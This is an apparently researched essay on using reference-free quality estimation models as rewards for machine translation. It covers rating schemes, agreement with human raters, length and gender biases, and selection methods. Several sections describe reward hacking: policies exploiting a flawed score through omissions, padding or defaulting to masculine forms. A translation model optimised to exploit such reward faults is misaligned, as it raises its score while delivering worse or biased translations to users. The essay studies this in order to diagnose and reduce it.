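# Quality Estimation Without References as a Reward for Machine Translation, and What Goes Wrong When It Is Optimised

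## What quality estimation is and how it becomes a reward

Machine translation quality estimation (QE) is the task of predicting how good a translation is from only the source text and the translation. Most older scoring methods also need a reference, which is a human translation of the same source to compare against. A QE model needs no reference, so it can score a translation as soon as a system produces it. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, dates the task's present form to 2009, when Lucia Specia and colleagues trained models on translations that people had scored by hand. QE has had its own competition at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, since 2012. The survey gives modest examples of its use, in which QE helps a reader decide whether to trust an output or helps a translation company hold back bad translations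 before delivery.

In those uses, the score only describes a translation that already exists. Developers have since also used it to choose which of several translations a system outputs, or to train the system itself. The score then serves as a reward, meaning a number that selection or training is meant to raise. How reliable such a reward is depends on what the QE model learned to predict, which is human ratings.

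### How people rate translations

The simplest scheme is direct assessment (DA), in which a rater reads a translation and gives it a single score from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so researchers usually normalise the scores before averaging them, typically by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) calculates a score from individual errors instead of asking for an overall impression. Expert annotators mark every error and give it a type (accuracy, terminology, style and so on) and a severity, which determines how many points it deducts. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a minor error generally deducts 1 point and a major error 5, so a translation with two minor errors and one major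 error scores −7. Other versions add a "critical" level that deducts 10 points and divide the total by the number of words, so that a long text does not score worse merely because of its length.

Error span annotation (ESA) falls between the two. Annotators mark error spans as minor or major but don't classify them by type. They then use a slider to give a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) took its human scores from a newer variant, contrastive ESA, which Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues designed (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). Annotators see several translations of the same document side by side and score them in steps of five points, using a written description for each band of the scale. A score between 45 and 60, for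 example, means the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision.

None of these schemes measures quality precisely. When Zouhar and colleagues had two professional translators score the same English–Japanese translations under ordinary ESA, their scores differed by an average of 15.9 points out of 100. Clearer guidelines and the stepped scale reduced this to 13.4. In a larger campaign with ten translation systems (one of them a human translator), the difference was between 17 and 20 points, depending on how many translations appeared on the screen. With one translation on the screen, the average scores of the best and eighth-best systems were only 9.5 points apart, about half the typical disagreement between two raters of a single translation. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) found similar disagreement when ten annotators scored 651 Chinese–English translations. The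 ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. Averaging over many translations reduces this noise, but a model trained on individual ratings is fully exposed to it.

### From ratings to a model

CometKiwi, which Ricardo Rei and colleagues released in 2022, is the QE model behind much of the later work on rewards. It splits the source and the translation into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into one sequence, with a separator between the two texts. The sequence goes into InfoXLM, a multilingual neural network encoder already trained on text in about a hundred languages. In each layer of the encoder, each token's vector takes in information from all the other tokens in both languages, so the vector for an English word can reflect, for example, whether the German source contains anything that corresponds to it. CometKiwi then forms a weighted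 mixture of the layers and keeps the vector at the first position as a summary of the pair. A regression head, which is a small feed-forward network, maps that summary to a single number r(x, y) for source x and translation y. A value near 1 means the translation is excellent, and a value near 0 means it is useless.

Training consists of making this number match human scores. If sᵢ is the human score of the i-th rated translation, the loss is the mean squared error

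L = (1/n) Σᵢ (r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − sᵢ)²

and gradient descent adjusts the regression head and the encoder together to reduce it. The ratings came from WMT's direct assessments of 2017 to 2019 and from a dataset called MLQE-PE, whose sentences come from Wikipedia and Reddit. MLQE-PE has 7,000 training sentences for each of seven language pairs. That is a small base for a model that people apply to dozens of languages, and MQM ratings cover even fewer: in the QE data that WMT released in 2023, Zhao and colleagues count MQM training sets for only three language pairs, with between about 17,000 and 37,000 examples each.

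The loss is an average over translations that people rated, nearly all of which came from ordinary translation systems in normal use. It places no direct constraint on r(x, y) for other kinds of text, such as a fluent sentence on the wrong subject or an output in the wrong language. The score also comes without an explanation. Lee, Kim and Yoo (2026), in *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling*, criticise CometKiwi for not showing how particular words contributed to its score, which makes a wrong score hard to spot from the score alone.

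Two later models address some of this. xCOMET, from Nuno Guerreiro and colleagues, predicts MQM-style error spans along with an overall score, so a user can at least see which words lowered the score. It is also much larger, at 3.5 or 10.7 billion parameters. Google trained MetricX-24 in two stages, first on normalised DA scores and then on a mixture of DA and MQM scores on a common scale from 0 to 25. Higher scores on that scale mean worse translations, so a developer has to flip the sign to use the score as a reward.

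Unlike CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-24 accept input with or without a reference, which is the difference that matters most for training. xCOMET can take the source and the translation, the translation and a reference, or all three. MetricX-24 takes a single string with plain labels before the source, the candidate translation and, if there is one, the reference. The same network can therefore serve as a QE reward during training and as a reference-based metric in the later evaluation. This is convenient, but it makes the evaluation less independent than it looks. Certain inputs also exploit the optional reference slot itself.

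All three models learn to predict an absolute score, though a reward mostly has to tell better from worse among translations of the same source. ReMedy, which Shaomu Tan and Christof Monz published in 2025, starts from that observation and treats translation evaluation as reward modelling, in the sense in which developers of chat assistants use the term. It learns from pairs of translations, y⁺ and y⁻, of which human raters scored the former higher, and its central loss is

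−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters this loss, so a rater's general strictness cancels out as long as the same person rated both. The 9-billion-parameter version did better than larger evaluators, among them a 13-billion-parameter MetricX, on the WMT test sets of 2022 to 2024. Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, in *PEAR*, take the idea a step further. Their model reads both candidates at once and predicts which is better and by how much, and on the WMT24 data it beat otherwise matched QE models that score one candidate at a time.

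### Why developers want a score without references

The alternative to QE is a reference-based metric. BLEU, the oldest still in wide use, measures what share of the word sequences in a translation also occur in the reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short. chrF does something similar with sequences of characters. Both are lexical metrics, which count overlap without considering meaning, so a correct paraphrase loses points. Learned metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. BLEURT compares the translation with the reference, while COMET-22, which is related to CometKiwi and has the same training data, computes embeddings of the source, the translation and the reference and predicts a score from all three.

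References cost money because professional translators have to write them from scratch, and few exist for most languages. Even WMT does not always have them. In 2025, its English–Maasai references were not ready when the evaluation began, and English–Italian had none by design. In 2026, WMT announced that references would come from human correction of machine output or from automatic generation, instead of translation from scratch.

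Another reason to estimate quality without references is that the reference is sometimes worse than the machine translation. Lavie and colleagues report that in the human evaluation of 2025, the professional reference placed between 9th and 11th of 19 entries for English–Russian and between 11th and 13th of 19 for English–Chinese. FLORES-200, a widely used test set, has flawed references too. A metric that rewards closeness to such a reference penalises a system for improving on it. Lavie and colleagues also compared language pairs with strong references to pairs with weak ones. System-level agreement with human raters was 0.15 lower for both chrF and BLEU where the references were weak. The evaluators whose agreement rose most on those pairs all worked without a reference. The comparison does not isolate reference quality, since the languages differ as well, but the pattern is hard to explain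 otherwise.

Earlier work on training translation systems by reinforcement learning generally had to use references. In 2017, Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber wanted to train a system on ratings from its users. They had no such ratings, so they simulated them by computing each translation's BLEU score against a reference and adding noise to imitate human raters. This works for studying feedback in the laboratory, but it is of limited use for building better systems, because anyone who has a reference for every training sentence could also train on the references directly. A QE score needs no reference, so any text in the source language can be used for training, and the feedback comes from a model of human ratings instead of a measure of word overlap.

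### Three ways to use the score

The policy π(y | x) is the translation model, treated as a probability distribution over possible translations y of a source x. For a given source, the policy produces N candidates y₁, …, y_N.

Selection leaves the policy alone and outputs the candidate with the highest score:

y* = argmax r(x, yᵢ), over i = 1, …, N

This is called QE decoding, or QE reranking. The system must generate and score N candidate translations for each one it delivers.

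Preference training moves the computation to an earlier stage. The developer scores the candidates for many sources and pairs them, for example by matching the highest-scoring candidate y⁺ with the lowest-scoring one y⁻. Training then raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻. It often uses only the order of the candidates and ignores the size of the gap in r, so an error in the score does harm when it is large enough to reverse that order.

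In reinforcement learning the score enters the training objective itself. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over sources x and over translations y that the current policy generates. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model π₀ with which training began, and β sets the price of moving. (Some methods leave this term out.) In practice the algorithm samples a few translations, scores them, and makes each one more or less likely according to whether its score lies above or below the average.

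The three uses put different amounts of pressure on r. Selection can only choose among texts that the original model already produces fairly often. Preference training on a fixed set of candidates learns from the same texts, but can generalise from them. Reinforcement learning generates and scores new outputs after every update, so if a strange kind of text scores highly, the policy can produce more of it and then drift towards even stranger text. All three uses compare translations of the same source, so the relevant figures for QE accuracy are those that measure such comparisons.

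### How well the scores agree with people

WMT compares automatic evaluators with human raters at two levels. System-level agreement asks whether an evaluator puts whole translation systems in the right order once it has averaged its scores over a test set. The measure is soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems i and j, the organisers compute one p-value from the human scores and another from the automatic scores, each expressing how confidently those scores place one system above the other, and then take

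SPA = 1 − average of |pᵢⱼ(human) − pᵢⱼ(automatic)|

An evaluator scores 1 if it always reaches the same statistical conclusion as the humans, and near 0.5 if it cannot tell any systems apart.

To measure segment-level agreement, the organisers take all pairs of translations of the same source passage and count how often the evaluator ranks a pair in the same order as the human rater, or ties them where the human gave equal scores. The table gives both figures from Lavie and colleagues for some of the 2025 evaluators, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references.

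| Evaluator | Input besides the translation | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (prompts GPT-4.1 mini) | source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| chrF | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, QE version | source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
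| Sentinel-cand | nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | source | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | source only, no translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The two "sentinel" rows are controls. Sentinel-src does not take the translation as input, so it gives all translations of a passage the same score. It is credited only for pairs that the human rater also judged a tie, apparently about 19% of them. Guessing the order of every pair at random would therefore score about 0.40, and even the best segment-level figures in the table are only modestly above that. Sentinel-cand takes only the translation as input. It can assess whether a text reads well but not whether it matches the source in meaning, yet it scored higher than CometKiwi at both levels. It also did so on the two language pairs without references.

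CometKiwi was among the best reference-free metrics in 2022, and the 2025 test was unusually hard on it, so the 2025 result doesn't show that it is worthless. The test was hard for three reasons: the organisers chose difficult sources, used paragraph-length passages although CometKiwi was trained on sentences, and included languages far from its training data. The strong results of chrF surprised the organisers too, and they call for further analysis. The test is still informative about using CometKiwi as a reward, because a policy in training can also produce texts unlike the ones CometKiwi was trained on.

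Claude 4's results show why the two levels need separate attention. It was among the best evaluators at ranking systems but among the worst at ordering two translations of the same passage, where it did worse than random guessing. This is probably partly because language models give round numbers, which produce many ties. Its scores could have been used to choose a translation system, but they would have made poor labels for preference pairs.

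A year later, language-model judges had the highest scores at both levels. *Hy-MT3* reproduces part of the organisers' results for 2026, on eight priority translation directions. Gemini 3.6 Flash, without a reference, scored 0.924 at the system level and 0.736 at the segment level. COMET-22 scored 0.862 and 0.610, the largest xCOMET 0.822 and 0.540, and CometKiwi 0.724 and 0.426, the lowest at both levels among the systems listed. These scores are not directly comparable with the previous year's, because the segment-level measure is now a correlation between differences in scores, and the languages and references also changed. The Tencent team is also promoting its own evaluator, TransRubric, a set of instructions for a language-model judge, though this does not affect the order of the other systems. It places TransRubric just ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash at the segment level, with 0.744, and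 just behind it at the system level, with 0.920.

People still use small encoders as rewards mostly because they cost less to run. A reinforcement-learning run may need millions of scores, and calling a large language model for each one is slow and expensive. That gap may be narrowing, judging by the subtitle of the WMT organisers' 2026 findings, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which appears in the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

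Two further results from 2025 are more directly relevant to optimisation than the averages are. Several translation systems produced output in the wrong language, dialect or script, for example Serbian in Latin letters where the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator detected catastrophic translations, meaning those to which the human rater gave fewer than 10 points out of 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that are flagged. For English–Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, CometKiwi 55% and chrF 17%. For English–Arabic, most evaluators scored between 76% and 84%, but Sentinel-src, which does not see the translation, also scored 76%. So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that an evaluator could score fairly well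 by flagging all of them.

The organisers also repeated the system-level comparison without the translation systems that had probably used automatic metrics in training. COMET-22's agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and CometKiwi's rose from 0.526 to 0.551. Agreement barely changed for chrF and BLEU, which hardly anyone optimises any more. We would expect this if optimising a metric makes it a worse guide to quality.

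### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while quality, as judged by humans, stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually paraphrased as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Reward hacking is a narrower term for a model scoring highly by exploiting a fault in the reward rather than by translating better.

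Mere noise in the score does not produce a fall in quality. Suppose r = q + e, where q is the true quality of a candidate and e an independent error with mean zero, and suppose both follow normal distributions with variances σ_q² and σ_e². Among candidates with score r, the expected true quality is

E[q | r] = μ + (σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)) · (r − μ)

where μ is the average quality. The fraction is less than 1, so the winner is on average not as good as its score suggests. It is positive, though, so a higher score still means a better translation in expectation, and picking the top candidate still helps. Trouble comes from errors that are rare, large and attached to a particular kind of output.

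An invented example shows how little of this an agreement figure reveals. Let 98% of a model's candidates be ordinary translations with true quality spread evenly between 60 and 80, and let the QE model score every one of them exactly right. The remaining 2% leave out half the source. Their true quality is 40, but they read smoothly and the QE model gives each of them 90. Take two candidates at random, and the QE model orders them correctly about 96% of the time, far better than any evaluator at WMT. Its average score over a test set is only one point too high. Now use it for selection:

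| Candidates per source | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 69.4 |
| 4 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| 16 | 81.9 | 68.1 |
| 100 | 88.6 | 45.3 |

Selection works with four candidates, because only 8% of sources have a defective one and the best of the ordinary candidates usually wins. With sixteen, 28% of sources have a defective candidate, which always wins, and the result is worse than with no selection. With a hundred, 87% of sources have one. The score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the score would choose the last row.

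The agreement figure is not a useful warning because it weights all candidates equally, while selection uses only the top of the ranking, where the overrated candidates are concentrated. If preference pairs are built from sixteen candidates per source, 28% of them in this example would teach the policy to prefer the translation with half the content missing. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because each update makes defective outputs more common, from 2% at the start until they are most of what the policy produces. At the start of training, a defective output scores about 20 points above the policy's average, and the best possible ordinary translation scores about 10 points above it, so an update proportional to that advantage favours the defective output twice as strongly.

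## Errors in the scores before any optimisation: the length study

That example is invented, but researchers can look for real faults of the same kind without selecting or training anything. They assemble translations whose relative quality they already know and check whether the scores agree. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for length. It first appeared in October 2025, and later revisions added more evaluators and a stricter human check of the test material. Most of its authors work at Google, and the evaluator they examine most closely, MetricX-24, is also Google's.

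They define length bias as the gap between the score that an evaluator gives on average to translations of a certain length and the true quality of those translations:

Bias(l) = E[ θ̂ | length l ] − θ

Here θ̂ is the predicted quality, θ the true quality and l the length. Each comparison uses only translations with the same θ. Length bias means that the gap between θ̂ and θ changes with l. An evaluator that scored translations 3 points too low at every length would be biased in the ordinary sense, but it would have no length bias.

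### Passages of growing length

The first experiment uses WMT24++, a collection of professional translations from English into 55 languages and dialects, which other professionals then revised. Zhang and colleagues chose ten of the languages, including German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. They took the first five segments (each a sentence or two long) from each document and built five passages: segment 1 alone, segments 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. The passages are continuous text because the segments are consecutive in the original. If the segments contain no errors, neither do the passages, so the score should stay the same as the passages get longer.

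Scores fell in all ten languages as passages grew from one segment to five. On a 100-point scale, the drop ranged from 4.0 to 8.0 points across languages for the QE version of MetricX-24, and from 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi. The January 2026 version of the study also reports results for two language-model judges. Scores fell by 1.7 to 5.3 points with a version of Gemini 2.0 fine-tuned to list errors in the MQM style, and by 1.8 to 8.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was prompted without fine-tuning. With MetricX-24, the five-segment passage scored below the single segment in 80% of 472 documents.

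On this scale a minor MQM error loses 4 points and a major one 20, so MetricX-24 in effect penalised a flawless passage as if it contained one or two minor errors. The result assumes that the passages are flawless. MQM adds up penalties, so a text with a few minor errors per page should lose points as it gets longer. One unnoticed minor error in every two to four of the added segments would account for all of MetricX-24's drop. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors cannot be that frequent, since the translators worked with the full document in view and the revisers often rewrote segments completely. That is plausible, but professional references ranked only in the middle in some of WMT's 2025 rankings, and it would be surprising if the passages in this study had no errors at all.

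In a follow-up for German and Chinese, the researchers inserted one error in the first segment and then lengthened the passage as before. When the error was major, MetricX-24's score changed less as they added clean segments. A minor error made little difference. This suggests that length affects the score most when the text offers no strong evidence of quality either way, as is usual with good translations.

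### Paraphrases of equal quality

In the joined passages, source and translation both get longer, whereas the second experiment keeps the source fixed, which is closer to how QE is used as a reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced five rephrased translations of each source passage, and the researchers kept the shortest and the longest. Two professional annotators compared each pair without being told which was which. A pair stayed in the study only if both annotators independently judged the two translations equal in quality, which excluded 92 of 1,851 pairs and left 1,759.

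An evaluator without length bias should score the shorter translation higher half the time.

| Evaluator | Pairs scored | Ties | Shorter translation scored higher (a tie counts as half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 1,759 | 0.0% | 55.3% |
| MetricX-24, QE version | 1,759 | 0.5% | 54.2% |
| xCOMET-XL | 1,759 | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 731 | 14.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 940 | 18.2% | 49.5% |
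| Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge | 1,759 | 11.7% | 41.5% |

With 1,759 pairs, chance could move a figure by about 2.3 points in either direction. The three trained metrics therefore show a real but slight preference for shorter translations. CometKiwi scored the shorter translation higher in 55% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a neutral metric. The two small language models showed no detectable preference on the pairs for which they produced a readable answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash has the largest deviation in the table, and it favours longer translations. The annotators may have missed small differences in quality that went with length. That could explain the result for CometKiwi or Gemini-2.5-Flash, but is unlikely to explain both, because their preferences are in opposite directions.

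The January version reported averages between 55% and 64% for MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, on pairs that differed in length by at least 2.5%. The effect looks smaller now that two annotators have vetted every pair.

The pooled figure for CometKiwi is misleading, however. Adding up the study's counts for the separate languages gives about 50% for translations out of English and about 59% for translations into English. Into English, the figure also rises with the difference in length, from 53% where the longer translation has up to 20 extra tokens to 69% for 20 to 40 and 71% for 40 to 60. Beyond 60 it reaches 86%, but on only 28 pairs. A developer who uses CometKiwi as the reward to train a system to translate Japanese or Korean into English therefore has more reason to worry than the table suggests, while a developer training on English to German may have none.

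Zhang and colleagues considered whether the preference for shorter candidates might arise because translations naturally expand in some languages and contract in others. They correlated each language's usual ratio of target to source length with the preference. Of 24 tests, one was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. That test was for CometKiwi into English (r = 0.69), but a rank correlation on the same ten data points was not significant.

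### Where MetricX's length penalty comes from

Zhang and colleagues traced the penalty on long passages to the human ratings used to train MetricX-24. They joined consecutive rated segments into blocks of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and found that the share of blocks with no errors fell as the blocks got longer. MetricX-24 also predicted fewer perfect scores for longer inputs.

There is nothing wrong with the ratings themselves. If 70% of single segments are error-free and errors occur independently, only 17% of five-segment passages will be error-free (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). When a model trained to minimise squared error cannot determine for certain whether a passage contains a mistake, its best prediction is more errors for a longer passage. Its predictions can then be right on average at every length and still be too harsh on error-free passages, because a penalty cannot fall below zero and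 any uncertainty raises the predicted penalty above that. We would therefore expect some of the drop in the first experiment from any imperfect predictor. The harm comes when the model also predicts more errors for the longer of two translations of the same source, which has no particular reason to contain more.

The larger public versions of MetricX-24 showed no sign of separating length from quality better than the smallest. For translations out of English, the Large, XL and XXL versions scored the shorter paraphrase higher in 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of pairs. For translations into English, all three figures were within about one percentage point of 50%. Access to a reference reduced the length penalty on the joined passages, plausibly because a reference indicates how long a good translation should be, but did not remove it.

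The repair that the researchers tried is simple. Instead of the total error rating, they trained a MetricX model to predict error density, which is the rating divided by the length of the segment:

D = θ̂(x, y) / l

Human annotators mark roughly as many errors per token in long texts as in short ones, so error density has almost no length trend for the model to learn. Multiplying the predicted density by the length l returns the score to its ordinary scale. With this change, the distributions of predicted density became nearly identical across lengths, as they are in the human ratings, and the penalty on joined passages of more than three segments shrank.

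Agreement with human raters barely changed. Soft pairwise accuracy rose from 86.9 to 87.8 (out of 100) on single sentences. On blocks of up to 2,000 tokens it fell from 85.9 to 84.7, and segment-level accuracy fell from 74.5 to 73.1. Those losses are small, but they fall on the long texts that the repair was meant to help. Zhang and colleagues present density training as a test of their diagnosis, not a finished product, and they report its effect on the joined passages but not on the paraphrase pairs. A reward based on density training also needs the multiplication at the end, because density alone improves whenever a translation gains a few harmless extra words, and a policy trained on it would be rewarded for padding.

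### Wrong dates in Greek

A test of specific translation errors also shows how uneven the scores can be. Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, started from professional Greek translations of 1,212 English sentences. Two translation experts made 1,850 faulty versions, each with one deliberate error from a set of 15 types. CometKiwi scored the correct translation above the faulty one in 94.49% of cases. For comparison, the study included five general-purpose embedding models, which turn a sentence in any language into a vector. These were used to score each translation by how closely its vector aligned with that of the source.

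| Type of error | Examples | CometKiwi: correct one scored higher | CometKiwi: average difference in score | Five embedding models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 150 | 100% | 0.110 | 91–97% |
| Omission | 150 | 99% | 0.120 | 81–93% |
| Number | 150 | 89% | 0.015 | 97–99% |
| Pronoun and coreference | 75 | 89% | 0.013 | 40–61% |
| Tense and aspect | 150 | 83% | 0.011 | 47–71% |
| Date and time | 75 | 72% | 0.003 | 93–100% |

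With only 75 examples, the 72% for dates and times could be off by ten points in either direction, but it is still well below the results of the embedding models, none of which were trained on translation ratings. Multilingual encoders can evidently detect a changed year or hour, but CometKiwi gives such changes little weight. A possible reason is that ordinary translation systems rarely get dates wrong, so the training ratings contained few examples of how much raters mark down such errors.

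The average difference in score matters more for a reward than the percentage does. In this test the two translations are identical apart from the error, so even a difference of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 decides the ranking. Real candidates for the same source also differ in word choice, order and style, so a candidate with the wrong date can rank first if its wording elsewhere raises its score slightly.

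### Grammatical gender

English often leaves a person's gender unspecified where the target language has to mark it. A translator working into Italian must normally choose a masculine or a feminine form for "the academic", and neither is better without further information. GAMBIT+, a test set that Giorgos Filandrianos and colleagues published in 2025, covers ambiguous occupation terms like this in 33 language pairs. Each source text comes with two translations that differ only in the grammatical gender of the occupation and of the words that agree with it, so an unbiased evaluator should score them alike.

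*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 evaluators on translations from English and found that most scored the masculine version significantly higher. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) later measured the ratio of feminine to masculine scores, including for newer models. CometKiwi's ratio ranged from 0.978 for French to 0.994 for German. The larger CometKiwi model of 2023 favoured the masculine version more strongly, with a ratio of 0.903 for French. MetricX-24 XL's ratio ranged from 0.970 to 0.999.

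A gap of 2% is large compared with the penalty for a wrong date. If CometKiwi gives a masculine French translation 0.80, a ratio of 0.978 puts the feminine one at about 0.78. That difference is roughly six times the average drop in score for a wrong date in the Greek test, although the languages and texts are not the same. The gap also matters when a translation must reach a fixed score to count as good enough. In an English–Italian example from Zaranis and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the equally valid feminine ones.

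When the source states the gender, CometKiwi usually scores the correct form higher. Its error rate in the 2024 tests was 11%, but it made 1.7 times as many errors when the person was a woman. Jang and colleagues reduced the imbalance by having a language model write versions of a translation with the gender changed. The more the QE scores of those versions diverged, the more weight they gave to a language-model judge. For Spanish, this raised CometKiwi's ratio from 0.983 to 0.995. The method needs several calls to a large model for affected translations, which removes much of the reason for using a small encoder as a reward.

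### Which of these faults training could exploit

None of these four studies trained a translation system on the scores, so we can only infer how a policy would respond to the faults. Its response depends on whether it controls the property that the evaluator misjudges.

The penalty on long passages largely cancels when training compares several translations of the same source, because the policy cannot shorten the source. The penalty still distorts any procedure that ranks or filters texts of different lengths together. The policy does control how many words it uses for a given source, so a slight preference for brevity can add up over thousands of updates, and outputs have grown or shrunk in training with such rewards. Training with CometKiwi is more likely to produce terse wording than missing content, at least for single sentences, since CometKiwi penalised nearly every omission in the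 Greek test. Gemini-2.5-Flash would instead favour longer translations.

Masculine forms are just as easy to exploit. Whenever the source leaves gender open, choosing the masculine raises the expected score without penalty. Wrong dates are different, because CometKiwi still scored the correct date higher more often than not. A policy gains nothing by changing dates, but if its dates became less accurate while it improved something else, the reward would do little to prevent that.

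The closest test of these predictions is a selection experiment by Zaranis and colleagues. They had the translation model TowerInstruct produce 50 candidates for each English sentence that left gender open, and kept the candidate with the highest QE score. Their measure of imbalance is zero when masculine and feminine forms are equally common and negative when masculine forms dominate. It was −45.7 without selection and −46.8 with CometKiwi, slightly further from balance. With the largest CometKiwi model of 2023 it was −43.5, closer to balance, although that model had shown the stronger preference for masculine forms when two translations differed only in gender. The 50 candidates differ in many ways, so gender is only one of the things that affect which scores highest, and the preference measured in isolation did not predict even the direction of the change.

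## Choosing the best-scored of many translations

The gender experiment optimised a score in the simplest way, by keeping the best-scored of 50 candidates. This involves no training, so any change in the output comes from the score and the candidates. Several research groups have asked people to rate translations selected this way, and their findings conflict.

### Two ways to choose

A translation system normally produces a single output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at each step, while beam search keeps a few partial translations at each step and returns the most probable finished one. Selection needs more varied candidates, so the developer samples N translations, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. One improbable token can spoil the rest of a translation, so many developers exclude such tokens. Epsilon sampling, for instance, excludes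 any token whose probability is below a threshold such as 0.02.

Where QE decoding keeps the candidate with the highest QE score, MBR decoding (minimum Bayes risk, a name from decision theory) uses a reference-based metric u. For lack of a reference, it compares each candidate with all the others, treating each of those in turn as a "pseudo-reference", and keeps the candidate with the highest average:

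y* = argmax (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ u(yᵢ, yⱼ), over i = 1, …, N

If the model's samples resemble what human translators would write, a candidate close to most of the samples should also be close to a human reference.

Suppose a model has produced four candidate translations of the German sentence "Der Vertrag läuft Ende März aus" ("The contract expires at the end of March"). The scores here are invented.

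| Candidate | QE score | Similarity to A | to B | to C | to D | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The contract expires at the end of March. | 0.82 | – | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| B. The contract runs out at the end of March. | 0.80 | 0.90 | – | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| C. The contract ends in late March. | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | – | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| D. The parties signed the contract in spring. | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | – | 0.38 |

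QE decoding picks D, which is fluent and wrong, because the QE model overrates it. MBR decoding picks A and ranks D last because D resembles none of the others. This protects against errors that appear in only one candidate, but not against errors that many candidates share. If three of the four candidates wrongly had the contract starting at the end of March, MBR decoding would pick one of those three, whereas a good QE model could still find the correct one.

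QE decoding needs one evaluation per candidate, while MBR decoding compares every candidate with every other. The number of comparisons therefore grows with roughly the square of the number of candidates, from 12 for four candidates to about 16,000 for 128 and about a million for 1,024. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022), whose title has become the common name for both methods, reduced the computation by using QE scores to shorten the list before applying MBR decoding. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) compared each of 1,000 candidates with only five pseudo-references, which took 5,000 comparisons and still gave much higher scores than beam search. Neither shortcut reduces the computation needed to generate the candidates, which grows linearly with their number under both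 methods and can be a large part of the total when the translator is a large language model.

The number of candidates worth generating varies by sentence. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew 1,024 candidates per sentence and measured quality with COMET-22 as the pool grew. With a 2-billion-parameter translation model, about 60% of sentences reached 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the others kept improving. Sentences gained most when the model was unsure of its greedy translation, with a rank correlation between uncertainty and gain of 0.69 for MBR decoding with COMET-22 and 0.43 for selection with CometKiwi. The correlation is probably higher for MBR decoding partly because COMET-22 both chose the translations and measured the gain. The gains were also measured only with a metric, not with human ratings. An uncertain model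 produces more varied candidates, which include more good translations but also more that are overrated.

### Selecting among Gemini's translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested selection on a large language model. They sampled 128 translations of each source from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many different metrics. Selection by MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, had these effects:

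| Measure | Greedy decoding | Best of 128 by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (0 to 25, lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.349 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| chrF (higher is better) | 57.2 | 49.3 |

Taken at face value, MetricX-QE's own score would mean that selection removed 70% of the errors. The score from XCOMET-XXL, the largest xCOMET model, also improved, but this is not fully independent confirmation, because both models learned from WMT's human ratings and a learned metric tends to overrate translations chosen by a related one. chrF fell by almost 8 points, which could mean that the translations got worse, or only that their wording moved away from the reference.

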